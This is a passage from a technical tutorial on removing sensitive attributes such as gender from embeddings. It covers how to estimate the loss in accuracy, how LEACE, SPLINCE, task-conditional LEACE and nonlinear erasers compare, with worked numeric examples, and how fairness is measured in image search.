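3. Convert the two within-group values into distances, Δ₁ and Δ₀, by multiplying the inverse of Φ by √2.
4. Compute the shift δ = π₀Δ₀ − π₁Δ₁.
5. Predict Φ((Δ₁ + δ)/√2) for positives from group 1 against negatives from group 0, and Φ((Δ₀ − δ)/√2) for the reverse.
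6. Subtract these predictions from the values measured in step 2 and weight the differences by the shares of the pairs.

The result is the expected loss on cross-group pairs, and it requires no eraser.

### How well the estimate works

He and colleagues tested it on CelebA, about 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes such as "smiling" and "wearing necktie". They chose 100 pairs of a task label and an attribute in advance and kept the 85 with enough photographs in every category. The size of β ranged from 0 to 0.68, the value for smiling and high cheekbones. They embedded the photographs with four models (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE), applied LEACE, which makes the average embedding equal in both groups, and compared the measured losses with the estimates.

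The estimates accounted for 92% to 96% of the variation (R²) in cross-group loss between the combinations, depending on the model. Their average error was about 0.003, compared with an average loss of 0.011 to 0.014. A regression on the size of β alone had an average error of 0.014, about as large as the loss itself. A developer therefore needs to know how well the classifier separates cases within each group, as well as β. Losses were largest and varied most among the strongly associated combinations, averaging 0.031 to 0.039 in the top third by |β|, so these combinations probably account for much of the high R².

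The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- The label and the attribute each have two values.
- Scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in all four combinations of label and attribute.
- Erasure does not change the ranking within groups.
- The eraser works as well on new data as on the data used to fit it.

The assumption that the data follow a bell curve matters least. In simulations with skewed or heavy-tailed data, the average error stayed between 0.002 and 0.004, though those tests used a version of the formula that takes the within-group AUROCs after erasure. The last assumption matters more. With few examples for each dimension of the embedding, the eraser only partly removes the attribute from new cases, and the formula overestimates the loss, by 0.017 to 0.029 in the simulations. On the chest X-rays, the loss estimated in advance was 0.146 and the measured loss was 0.128.

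The third assumption causes an error in the other direction. On CelebA, cross-group pairs accounted for 76% to 80% of the linear classifier's total loss, and the rest came from poorer ranking within groups, which the formula ignores. When β was small, more than half of the loss came from within groups. A cautious developer would add about a third to the estimate when β is large and would not rely on it when β is close to zero.

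The estimate does not apply to nonlinear classifiers. Small neural networks trained on the same erased embeddings lost only 0.0006 to 0.0017 on cross-group pairs, because LEACE leaves nonlinear patterns in place. He et al. also tested trained classifiers, not search. In search, retraining cannot make up for the erasure, and the ranking within groups may suffer more than it did on CelebA.

### Estimating the best achievable result

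The formula predicts what a linear eraser will do to an existing embedding. A developer may also want to know whether any other model could do better. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) defines two curves that each show the highest accuracy achievable at every level of unfairness.

The label-space trade-off is the best that a hypothetical classifier could achieve if it were given everyone's true label and attribute. Only the association between label and attribute limits it, so results above this curve are impossible. The data-space trade-off is the best that a classifier can achieve by learning from the available images. Results below this curve are possible with the present data, and results between the two curves might become possible with more or better data.

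To estimate the curves, Dehdashtian and colleagues built U-FaTE, a network that learns a new representation of the images. Its training objective rewards statistical dependence on the task label and penalises dependence on the attribute, with weights of 1 − λ and λ. For equal opportunity and equalized odds, it penalises only dependence on the attribute among people with the same label. The researchers trained the network for many values of λ between 0 and 1, fitted a small classifier to each representation, and plotted each classifier's accuracy against its fairness gap. For the label-space curve, the network also received the true labels and attributes as input.

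On CelebA, the task was to recognise high cheekbones, and the groups were young women, old women, young men and old men. Under equal opportunity, the label-space curve stayed close to 100%, since a perfect classifier has no equal opportunity gap. The data-space curve was about 20 percentage points lower where the gap was large and about 40 points lower where it was small. Most of the shortfall therefore came from limits on what a model could learn from the photographs rather than from a conflict between the labels. Under demographic parity, the label-space curve fell too, as Zhao and Gordon's bound requires.

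Accuracy and fairness barely conflicted when the task was to recognise a person's sex in FairFace, a dataset with seven racial groups. The data-space estimate combined an accuracy of 96% with an equal opportunity gap of 0.3 percentage points. The perfect classifier still had a demographic parity gap of 3.1 points, which can only be because the proportion of women differs between the racial groups.

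These curves are estimates, not guaranteed limits. U-FaTE may fail to find the best representation, which would place the curves too low. Dehdashtian and colleagues also estimated them without setting aside any images for testing, which could place them too high. A few of the more than 900 pre-trained models they compared with the curves beat the data-space estimate for FairFace, probably because those models had learned from other images. The data-space curve is therefore a benchmark that a large pre-trained model may beat.

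The formula from He and colleagues takes minutes to compute and shows whether linear erasure would lose too much accuracy. U-FaTE requires training many networks, but it can show whether improving a disappointing result requires a better method, better data or a different target.

### When the loss is small or only apparent

Many tasks have a β near zero, and removal then reduces accuracy only slightly. In the third of the CelebA combinations with the weakest association, |β| averaged 0.013 and the loss was close to zero. Removal can still reduce accuracy when β is small, because the attribute can matter in combination with other information. For example, whether a haemoglobin reading of 12.5 indicates anaemia depends on the patient's sex, even if anaemia is equally common in women and men. The eraser may also remove useful information that lies in the same direction as the attribute.

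β also depends on who is in the sample. A hospital that sends only its most severe cases to a research archive may create an association that its other patients do not show, or hide one that they do. The estimate should use the population that the developer wrote into the specification.

A larger problem is that the labels may be biased. Suppose 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are qualified, but the recruiters who labelled the data recorded only 20 of the women as qualified. The true β is zero, but the β calculated from the labels is 0.20.

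| Classifier | Accuracy by the recorded labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Selects everyone recorded as qualified | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Selects everyone who is qualified | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The second classifier is ten points less accurate than the first when measured against the recruiters' labels, but ten points more accurate when measured against actual qualifications. The Zhao and Gordon bound is correct here, but the errors it covers are disagreements with the recruiters. Dehdashtian and colleagues recommend equal opportunity as more practical than demographic parity, but switching to it does not solve the problem. The first classifier has no equal opportunity gap by the recorded labels, even though it finds all the qualified men and only half of the qualified women.

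Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) made this argument in *Unlocking Fairness*, using simulated data and records of defendants in a Florida county. They treated the recorded rates of reoffending as the truth, sampled the test cases so that both groups had the same rate, and then added biased labels. Among classifiers trained on the biased labels, fairer models scored lower when tested against more of the same labels, which is the familiar trade-off, but higher when tested against the unbiased labels.

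The result depends on the assumption that the groups truly have equal rates. When Wick and colleagues kept the original difference between the groups, enforcing equal selection lowered accuracy unless the labels were heavily biased, in which case it raised accuracy. They accept that the usual trade-off is real where groups differ. NeurIPS published the paper, but according to the NeurIPS meta-review (2019), the reviewers were dissatisfied with the experiments, though they found the ideas more interesting than those of most papers. One reviewer objected that all the data were synthetic.

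Biased sampling and biased labels need different remedies, so a developer has to know which problem the data have. When Wick and colleagues left positive cases from one group out of the training data, two methods that enforced fairness on that data overcorrected and favoured that group. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) re-examined these experiments in *How to be fair?* and found that reweighing, which gives under-represented combinations of group and label more weight in training, corrects biased sampling but not biased labels.

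Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) later provided evidence from real labels in *ABCFair*. They used records of 856 school students with two sets of labels: people's guesses about how each student would do, and the students' actual results. They trained several fairness methods on the guesses. As the methods became fairer, their accuracy fell when measured against other guesses but rose when measured against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worst on the actual results. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, but it comes from one small tabular dataset, not embeddings, and Defrance and colleagues acknowledge that the actual results probably contain some bias too. They add that datasets with two sets of labels are rare.

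A developer who suspects biased labels can create a small dataset of this kind by collecting better labels for a random sample of each group, such as a second reading by specialists or the outcome a year later, and computing β again. If β shrinks, part of the predicted loss was only disagreement with bad labels. For drains and collapsed lungs, β would probably stay high because drains are used to treat collapsed lungs, and the predicted loss would be a real loss of accuracy.

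## Choosing and fitting a removal method

Once developers have estimated and accepted the loss of accuracy, they need to choose an eraser. Linear erasers apply the same matrix to every embedding. Most have an exact formula and a proof that they hide the attribute, but only from linear classifiers. Nonlinear erasers are neural networks designed to hide the attribute from other neural networks as well. They tend to reduce accuracy more, and any proofs they have assume conditions that real training does not reach.

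Deleting words such as "she" and "her" before computing the embeddings can leave enough information to predict gender, so it is not a reliable substitute for an eraser. *TaCo* (Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies with labels for gender and for 28 occupations. A language model trained to predict gender was right 99% of the time on the full text and 90% after the deletion.

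### Mean projection and INLP

Suppose an employer has embeddings of two numbers for four applicants.

| Applicant | Qualified | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | Yes | (3, 1) |
| Ben | Yes | (1, −1) |
| Clara | Yes | (0, 2) |
| Dina | No | (−4, −2) |

The men average (2, 0) and the women (−2, 0). Mean projection removes each embedding's component along the difference between the group averages, so here it sets everyone's first number to zero. Both groups then average (0, 0), and linear guardedness requires only that the averages be equal. This is the subtraction from the first section, with the direction taken from the group averages. For a two-valued attribute, mean projection is the same as spectral attribute removal (SAL), which several experiments below use for comparison. The drawback is that the first number may also have carried information about qualifications, which would be lost.

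In iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the developer instead trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction that the classifier uses, and repeats both steps until a new classifier can no longer predict the attribute (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025, *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*). In the example, the first classifier subtracts the second number from the first, which gives 2 for both men and −2 for both women. Removing that direction moves Adam to (2, 2), Ben to (0, 0), Clara to (1, 1) and Dina to (−3, −3). The men now average (1, 1) and the women (−1, −1), so a second classifier can still separate the groups. The second round removes the only direction left, which moves everyone to (0, 0).

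INLP has destroyed the whole two-number embedding, while mean projection kept one of the numbers. A real embedding has hundreds of dimensions, but INLP can remove many of them. When Jourdan and colleagues compared erasers, they used INLP to remove between 200 and 750 of 768 dimensions. For a two-valued attribute, mean projection and LEACE remove one dimension and achieve guardedness on the fitting data in a single step, so there is now little reason to choose INLP.

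### LEACE

An eraser of the form Px + b achieves linear guardedness exactly when the matrix P turns the covariance between the embedding and the attribute into zero. Many matrices do this. LEACE is the one that changes the embeddings least, measured by the average squared distance between the old and new vectors. *LEACE* proves that the same matrix remains the best even if some directions count more than others in that distance. The formula is

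r(x) = x − W⁺ P_A W (x − μ).

Here μ is the average embedding. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two directions are correlated, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. P_A keeps only the part of the whitened embedding that lies along its covariance with the attribute. For a two-valued attribute the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c],

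where c lists the covariance of each number in the embedding with the attribute, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the embedding. For the four applicants, with men coded as 1 and women as 0, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The average embedding μ is (0, 0).
2. The first number has a variance of 6.5, the second has a variance of 2.5, and their covariance is 2.5. These values make up Σ.
3. The covariance with gender, c, is (1, 0), because only the first number differs on average between men and women.
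4. Inverting Σ gives cᵀΣ⁻¹ = (0.25, −0.25) and cᵀΣ⁻¹c = 0.25, so the fraction equals the first number minus the second.
5. LEACE subtracts that difference from the first number. For Adam the difference is 3 − 1 = 2, so (3, 1) becomes (1, 1).

| Applicant | Original | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Ben | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Clara | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
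| Dina | (−4, −2) | (0, −2) | (−2, −2) |
| Average squared change | | 6.5 | 4 |

Both erasers leave the second number unchanged. Mean projection replaces the first number with zero, while LEACE replaces it with the best linear estimate from the second number. This preserves as much of the correlation between the two numbers as guardedness allows, which is why LEACE makes the smaller change.

The example also shows the limits of the guarantee. After LEACE, both women are farther from the centre than both men, so a rule based on distance identifies everyone's gender. Even a linear rule does better than chance, since labelling anyone above 1.5 a woman is right for three of the four. The theorem applies to the loss that a linear classifier minimises in training, such as the logistic loss, not to its accuracy. A logistic regression trained on these four points would give everyone a 50% chance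 of being a woman.

Guardedness also holds only for the data used to fit the eraser. On new data, a small difference between the group averages remains. According to He and colleagues, the square of that difference, after whitening, is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of fitting examples, so doubling the number of examples roughly halves the squared difference. A developer should fit the eraser on training data, save the matrix and the average, and apply them unchanged to every later embedding.

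### SPLINCE

LEACE does not use task labels, so the smallest change may still remove much of what the task needs. SPLINCE, which the preprint spells "SPLICE", adds a second requirement. It sets the covariance with the attribute to zero, keeps the covariance with the task label exactly as it was, and makes the smallest change that satisfies both conditions. Holsteg and colleagues give the matrix as

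P = W⁺ V (UᵀV)⁻¹ Uᵀ W.

The columns of U span every whitened direction orthogonal to the covariance with the attribute. The columns of V span the covariance with the task label, plus every direction orthogonal to both covariances. SPLINCE moves each whitened point along the covariance with the attribute until it lies in the span of V's columns. This is impossible if the two covariances point in the same direction, because the matrix would have to both remove and preserve it.

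The covariance between the applicants' embeddings and being qualified is (1, 0.5). LEACE reduces it to (0.5, 0.5) and mean projection to (0, 0.5). SPLINCE restores the original covariance by making the first number twice the second, which puts Adam at (2, 1), Ben at (−2, −1), Clara at (4, 2) and Dina at (−4, −2). The average squared change is 4 under LEACE and 6.5 under SPLINCE.

### When the choice of eraser makes no difference

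After erasure, the first number is k times the second, where k is 0 for mean projection, 1 for LEACE and 2 for SPLINCE. A linear classifier with weights a and b therefore gives a score of (ak + b) times the second number. Training can choose a and b to reach the same best score whatever k is.

Holsteg and colleagues prove this in general. If two erasers remove the same subspace, and a developer then retrains a linear model without regularisation, both versions of the model make identical predictions. The proof has three steps:

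1. Two original embeddings become identical under one eraser exactly when they differ by something in the removed subspace, and therefore exactly when they become identical under the other eraser.
2. An invertible linear map consequently converts one set of erased embeddings into the other, and the matching conversion of the weights leaves every prediction unchanged.
3. If the training loss has a single best solution, the best solution for one eraser must convert into the best solution for the other.

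The theorem does not cover INLP, which usually removes a larger subspace, or task-conditional LEACE, which removes a different one. The theorem also has two important exceptions.

The equivalence fails when developers add regularisation, a penalty on large weights that helps prevent overfitting. If the best score for the applicants is 2 times the second number, the smallest sum of squared weights that produces it is 4 after mean projection, 2 after LEACE and 0.8 after SPLINCE. The penalty therefore shrinks the useful score most after mean projection and least after SPLINCE.

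The other exception is a model that nobody retrains. Suppose an existing classifier adds the two numbers in each embedding and accepts anyone whose sum is above −2.5, which gives the correct decision for all four original embeddings. After mean projection, it wrongly accepts Dina. After LEACE, it still classifies all four people correctly, but after SPLINCE it wrongly rejects Ben. Keeping the covariance with the task label therefore does not ensure better decisions, and Holsteg and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when SPLINCE should beat LEACE.

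### SPLINCE on biographies and toxic comments

Holsteg and colleagues' experiments suggest that the association between label and attribute matters most. In the first, they trained BERT, a language model, to recognise biographies of professors, erased gender from its final embeddings, and retrained a regularised logistic regression on 75,000 of the resulting embeddings. They sampled the biographies so that half were of professors, and varied how strongly being a professor was associated with gender. Men and women were equally likely to be professors at the weakest setting, while 90% of the men and 10% of the women were professors at the strongest, so β was 0.80. In the 25,000 test biographies, being a professor was not associated with gender.

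As gender and profession became more strongly associated, SPLINCE increasingly outperformed LEACE and SAL, both in overall accuracy and on the gender-profession combination with the lowest accuracy. At the strongest association, LEACE kept 7% of the squared size of the covariance with the profession and SAL kept 0.1%, while SPLINCE kept all of it by design. When the researchers made the penalty on large weights very small, the differences between the methods disappeared, as the theorem predicts.

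The second experiment removed language instead of gender. The task was detecting toxic comments in English, German and French, using embeddings from the multilingual model E5. When language and toxicity were most strongly associated, 1,500 of the 1,666 English training comments were toxic, compared with 83 of 833 in each of the other languages. SPLINCE again did better as this association grew.

In both experiments, the association was absent from the test data. That is the right test for a developer who expects the association to disappear in use, for example because it came from the way the training data was collected. It is less informative for a hospital where drains will still appear with collapsed lungs.

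The erasers differed much less on the full set of biographies, with all 28 professions and their natural association with gender. The gap in this table is the equal opportunity gap between men and women, in percentage points.

| Eraser | Accuracy, not retrained | Gap, not retrained | Accuracy, retrained | Gap, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.31% | 14.20 | 81.55% | 14.24 |
| SAL | 78.35% | 13.26 | 81.47% | 12.90 |
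| LEACE | 81.07% | 12.12 | 81.62% | 13.13 |
| SPLINCE | 81.11% | 12.36 | 81.64% | 13.27 |

Without retraining, SAL lowered accuracy by three points, while LEACE and SPLINCE lowered it by about 0.2 points. With retraining, none of the erasers measurably lowered accuracy. But none of them narrowed the 14-point gap between men and women by more than about two points, so a developer aiming for equal opportunity on this task would need more than linear erasure.

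### SPLINCE on Llama models

The choice of eraser should matter more for large language models, because researchers don't retrain the last layer for each debiasing experiment. Holsteg and colleagues gave three Llama models openings such as "the plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each of 320 professions had a stereotype score, for how strongly stereotypes link it to men, and a meaning score, for how strongly the word's meaning does. "Waiter" has a high meaning score and "waitress" a low one. The researchers fitted the erasers on 219 professions and tested them on the other 101, choosing test prompts so that the two scores were uncorrelated across them.

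The table shows what the odds of "he" over "she" are multiplied by when a score rises by one unit. A value of 1 means the score has no influence.

| Model | Score | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| | Meaning | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| | Meaning | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
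| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| | Meaning | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

All three erasers removed most of the influence of stereotypes, and the word's meaning always kept more influence with SPLINCE than with LEACE. With SPLINCE, the influence of meaning fell by almost a third in Llama 3, although Holsteg and colleagues write that SPLINCE preserved or increased it. In the two Llama 2 models, SPLINCE raised it by more than half, which is also a distortion, and LEACE stayed closer to the original. Erasing from the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B instead of only the last one made the distortion worse, raising the influence of meaning to 78.17 with SPLINCE and 26.12 with LEACE.

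In another test, the models had to name the person "he" refers to in sentences such as "The mechanic gave the clerk a present because he won the lottery". Half of the 792 test sentences matched gender stereotypes and half contradicted them. SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other erasers in two of the three models, mainly on the sentences that contradicted stereotypes. Accuracy fell as the researchers applied SPLINCE to more layers. They suspect that preserving the covariance with 40 professions at once constrains the method too much.

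### Task-conditional LEACE

SPLINCE still has the conflict described in the previous section, because it hides the attribute across the whole population but not among people with the same task label. Task-conditional LEACE, from He and colleagues, instead makes the group averages equal among people with the same label and leaves the association between label and attribute in place.

Suppose the first number in an embedding measures skill, averaging 1 for qualified and 0 for unqualified people of either gender. The second measures writing style, averaging 1 for men and −1 for women whatever their qualifications. If 75% of the men and 25% of the women are qualified, men average (0.75, 1) and women average (0.25, −1). LEACE has to remove the difference, (0.5, 2), which includes some skill. Between men and women with the same qualification label, the average difference is (0, 2), so task-conditional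 LEACE removes only style. Afterwards men still average 0.5 more on skill, matching the gap in qualification rates.

The formula has the same form as LEACE:

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P_C Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ).

P_C keeps the part of the whitened embedding that lies in the span of two covariances with the attribute, one among positive cases and one among negative cases. The eraser removes up to two directions, while LEACE removes one. Fitting it requires people labeled with both the attribute and the outcome, but applying it to new embeddings requires no labels.

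The method's advantage depends on β. For the third of the CelebA combinations with the strongest association, it avoided about two thirds of the cross-group loss that LEACE caused for linear classifiers. For the third with the weakest association, its loss exceeded that of LEACE by less than 0.001, probably because it removes the extra direction. Over all 85 combinations, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On the chest X-rays, where β is about 0.77, the method avoided about three quarters of the total linear loss.

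The method's guarantee covers only linear predictors and only the data used to fit it, and it is less reliable when a combination of labels is rare. For example, each training set of X-rays had only about 100 images that showed a drain but no collapsed lung, and He and colleagues had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from those images.

### From linear to nonlinear erasers

When Jourdan and colleagues applied LEACE to embeddings of biographies, it hid gender very well from logistic regression, but a small neural network could still recover it. Their own method, TaCo, splits the embeddings into 20 components, estimates how much each contributes to predicting gender and occupation, and deletes those that matter most for gender relative to occupation. TaCo hid gender from the neural network better than the linear erasers did, with a small loss of accuracy. Jourdan and colleagues argue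 that no model can recover what TaCo has deleted, but the remaining components may contain the same information in another form. The researchers also acknowledge that some components encode both gender and occupation.

They also mark on their graphs, as a reference point, how accurately someone could guess gender from occupation alone. If a classifier predicts occupations perfectly, gender can be guessed from its predictions at least that accurately. An eraser that pushes the accuracy of guessing gender below this point must make some occupations harder to recognise, so low leakage and high occupation accuracy become competing goals.

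Adversarial training, which Zhao and Gordon used in the census experiment, can also hide nonlinear patterns, but the network learns to defeat one particular adversary. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) describes the removal as often incomplete and the training as sometimes unstable. It cites earlier work by Elazar and Goldberg in which a newly trained classifier could recover the attribute.

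Some methods also add noise. *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) attaches two small trainable modules to a frozen model and trains one with task labels and the other with the sensitive attribute. It limits the length of the second module's output, adds random noise to it, and joins it to the first module's output for the final prediction. A separate penalty on the demographic parity gap addresses the sensitive information that remains in the task module's output. This method requires both kinds of labels and access to the model's layers, so someone who has only the embeddings cannot use it.

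Rate-distortion methods, such as FaRM and KRaM, do not use an adversary. They measure how many bits are needed to store a set of vectors to a given precision, a number that grows as the vectors spread out. Training increases this number for each group, which spreads out the group's embeddings so they no longer cluster together.

Obliviator measures statistical dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Roughly, HSIC measures whether people with similar embeddings also tend to share the attribute. With suitable measures of similarity, it is zero only if the embedding and the attribute are independent, so it also detects nonlinear dependence. Obliviator reduces HSIC between the new embedding and the attribute while keeping it high between the new embedding and the original one. A supervised version also keeps it high between the new embedding and the task labels. Obliviator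 works in rounds, up to 15 in the experiments below. Each round trains a network and then solves a matrix problem.

### The conditional autoencoder

Simai and colleagues object to Obliviator's use of HSIC to preserve information. Dividing every number in an embedding by 1,000 loses no information, but it can bring HSIC close to zero if the scale used to judge similarity stays the same. This makes HSIC an unreliable measure of whether the information has survived, so they use reconstruction instead.

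An encoder e turns the original embedding x into a code z, here of 512 numbers. A decoder d receives the code together with the person's true attribute value a and tries to rebuild x. Training minimises

average of ‖x − d(e(x), a)‖² + λ · HSIC(z, a).

The first term rewards a code that contains everything needed to rebuild the embedding. The decoder receives the attribute separately, so the code does not have to include it. The second term penalises the code if it does. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. The method uses attribute labels but no task labels.

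Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the attribute, the code retains H(X|A) bits about the embedding, which is the maximum from the previous section. An eraser can reach this maximum and still be useless for a particular task, as in that section's example with eight embeddings.

The proof also assumes that each embedding combines the attribute with other information that is statistically independent of it. Real data seldom satisfy this. In the biographies, for example, occupation is part of the information to preserve, but it is associated with gender. Simai and colleagues tested the effect of such dependence by simulating data from three hidden numbers and an attribute with four values, which they made increasingly dependent on the first number. A neural network trained on the codes could never guess the attribute better than chance,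 and the other two numbers remained almost fully recoverable. The first number became harder to recover, gradually at first and severely once the dependence was strong. Without independence, the method can still erase the attribute, but it also erases information associated with it.

### Results against Obliviator

Simai and colleagues tested the codes by training new neural networks to predict gender and occupation from them. Men make up 53.7% of the people in the biographies, so a network with a gender accuracy near 54% has learned almost nothing about gender.

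| Embeddings from | Gender accuracy, about | Occupation accuracy, autoencoder | Occupation accuracy, Obliviator versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56% and 61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56% to 65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50% to 70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66% to 74% |

Occupation accuracy was about 80.5% on the original BERT embeddings, so hiding gender from neural networks lowered it by six or seven points. LEACE lowered it by almost nothing on the same biographies, but a neural network can still recover gender afterwards. Increasing λ or training for longer erases more gender information but lowers occupation accuracy further. Gender accuracy was 60.4% and occupation accuracy 76.3% after 200 rounds of training, compared with 54.7% and 72.3% after 500 rounds.

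The second test used tweets labelled happy or sad, with race as the sensitive attribute. The race labels were guessed from dialect rather than reported by the writers. At a demographic parity gap of about 0.03, sentiment accuracy was about 69% with the autoencoder's codes, compared with about 60% for Obliviator without sentiment labels and 67% with them. On a third task, predicting whether a tweet mentions another user, the autoencoder only matched the version of Obliviator that uses task labels.

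These results are less impressive than they look, for two reasons. First, Simai and colleagues trained each method five times and reported the run with the best trade-off. This treats the methods alike, but a developer who trains once should expect somewhat worse results. Second, the codes are not fully independent of the attribute, because training approaches but does not reach the ideal that the theorem describes. A statistical test on samples of 1,000 tweets never detected dependence, but with 5,000 tweets it detected it in 10 of 20 samples for sentiment and 13 of 20 for mentions.

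The autoencoder also trains faster than Obliviator. On the BERT biographies, it takes about nine minutes, while 15 rounds of Obliviator take 25. However, its codes are not in the same format as the original embeddings, so an existing classifier will not work on them. The developer can either train a new classifier or convert the codes to the original format by running them all through the decoder with the same attribute value. The decoded vectors cannot contain more information about the attribute than the codes do, but reconstruction errors may lower the classifier's accuracy.

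### A guide to choosing

The choice of method depends first on the kind of downstream model. If the model is linear and the developer will retrain it with little regularisation, mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE give practically the same predictions. LEACE is the sensible default because it needs no task labels and changes the embeddings least. If the downstream model is a neural network, a linear eraser will reduce accuracy only slightly but offer little protection.

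| Situation | Method to try first | Labels for fitting | Cost and guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, weak association | LEACE | Attribute | Loss usually close to zero; linear guarantee |
| Linear model, strong association, equal selection rates required | LEACE | Attribute | Loss grows with β; linear guarantee, which does not ensure equal rates at a cut-off |
| Linear model, strong association, and the task label may reveal the attribute | Task-conditional LEACE | Attribute and task, for the same people | Smaller loss; linear guarantee within each task label |
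| Strong regularisation, or a model that nobody will retrain | LEACE and SPLINCE, compared on validation data | Attribute, plus task for SPLINCE | SPLINCE may keep more of the task signal or distort it; linear guarantee for both |
| Neural networks may use or attack the embeddings | Conditional autoencoder | Attribute | Six or seven points on the BERT biographies; no guarantee after real training |

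For the third row, a developer should count the people in each combination of task label and attribute before fitting anything. He et al. required at least 50 in each, which is a bare minimum. If one combination is almost empty, it is safer to collect more cases or use LEACE and accept the larger loss.

A developer without attribute labels can try fitting these erasers with predicted ones, as Ali and colleagues did with fair PCA.

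Whichever of these methods is used, a classifier may still be able to recover the attribute. If the attribute is confidential and recipients of the embeddings may try to infer it, He and colleagues recommend controls outside the embedding, such as restricted access and data use agreements.

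## Measuring the effect on image search and zero-shot classification

Unlike the classifiers in the previous section, image search and zero-shot classification compare image embeddings with text embeddings. They have no classifier to retrain, so any damage to the match between the two sets of embeddings directly affects the results.

### How the two sides match

CLIP is trained on batches of captioned images. For each caption, training computes the cosine similarity between the caption's embedding and that of every image in the batch, converts the similarities into probabilities, and adjusts both encoders to raise the probability of the caption's own image. It does the same for each image against all the captions. Many captions mention a man or a woman, which helps to identify the matching image, so both encoders learn to represent gender.

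Suppose a developer now removes gender from the text embeddings only. Before removal, the caption "a nurse on a ward" has the vector (4, 0, −3), where the three numbers stand for nursing, office work and gender (negative for female). The gender value is −3 because the model associates the word "nurse" with women.

| Photo | Vector | Cosine before | Caption changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
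| Female nurse | (4, 0, −3) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Male nurse | (4, 0, 3) | 0.28 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Hospital reception desk, nobody in view | (2, 1, 0) | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Removing gender from the caption's embedding gives the two nurse photos equal scores, but the empty desk now ranks above both. The caption's third number is zero, so the photos' gender components no longer affect the numerator of the cosine. They still add to the lengths of the photos' vectors in the denominator, which lowers the score of any photo that clearly shows a person's gender. Removing gender from the photos' embeddings as well returns the nurses to the top of the ranking.

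In real embeddings, bias can also differ between images and text. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024) measured this in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, using association tests that compare how close "male" and "female" lie to pairs of concepts such as career and family. In CLIP's image embeddings, men were associated with careers. The text embeddings had a strong link between gender and science, but in the image embeddings that link was weak, not statistically significant and in the opposite direction. A correction worked out on one kind of embedding may therefore not fit the other. Zhang and colleagues use the term "over-debiasing" for methods that reduce bias but damage the match between image and text embeddings.

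### MaxSkew@M

Most studies of image search measure fairness by MaxSkew@M, here with each group's share of the collection as the target. For one query it is

MaxSkew@M = max over groups g of log[(M_g / M) / (N_g / N)].

M_g is the number of people from group g among the first M results, and N_g is the number in the whole collection of N images. Researchers usually average the measure over many queries. A collection might have 600 photos of men and 400 of women, and the query might be "a person repairing a car".

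| Results counted | Men | Women | MaxSkew |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 9 | 1 | log(0.90/0.60) = 0.41 |
| First 100 | 78 | 22 | log(0.78/0.60) = 0.26 |
| First 700 | 450 | 250 | log(0.643/0.60) = 0.07 |
| All 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 0 |

A value of 0.41 means that men's share of the results is e^0.41, or 1.5, times their share of the collection. The ranking is the same in every row, but its score depends on how many results one counts. No group can have more images in the results than in the collection, so MaxSkew@M cannot exceed log(N/M). Lian and colleagues used M = 1,000 on a COCO collection of only 1,368 photographs, which limits the score to 0.31 and counts almost three quarters of the collection as results. People don't look through that much of a collection, so for a real search engine, M should be the number of results they see.

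A small M has the opposite problem, because chance alone produces skew. For results drawn at random from a large collection with equal numbers of men and women, MaxSkew would average about 0.21 for M = 10, 0.075 for M = 100 and 0.025 for M = 1,000. A developer who reports MaxSkew@10 should therefore also report the score of a random ranking.

The score also depends on the target, as the chief executive example showed. By the formula above, results that are 90% men score zero if the collection is also 90% men. *Fairness in vision-language text-to-image retrieval* (Lazzaro, Cinà and colleagues, 2026) points out that the make-up of a real collection is often unknown, so a fixed target such as equal shares is more practical. Papers also differ in which images they count. *CABIN* (Pang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) counts images whose similarity to at least one prompt is 0.5 or more, rather than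 the first M results. Because of these differences, scores from different papers are seldom comparable.

To test search on ordinary photographs, researchers take captioned images and replace gendered words in the captions with "person". The neutralised caption is the query, and Recall@K measures how often its own photograph comes back among the first K. This has several side effects:

- Other photographs may fit "a person riding a horse" equally well, but they count as errors.
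- Some captions still give gender away. The list of gendered words in the Flickr30K test by Lian and colleagues has nine entries, such as "woman" and "guy", but no pronouns, so "her horse" may survive.
- If a caption mentions a wedding dress, the right results are mostly women, and MaxSkew counts this as bias.
- No query names a gender, so the test cannot detect damage to explicit queries.

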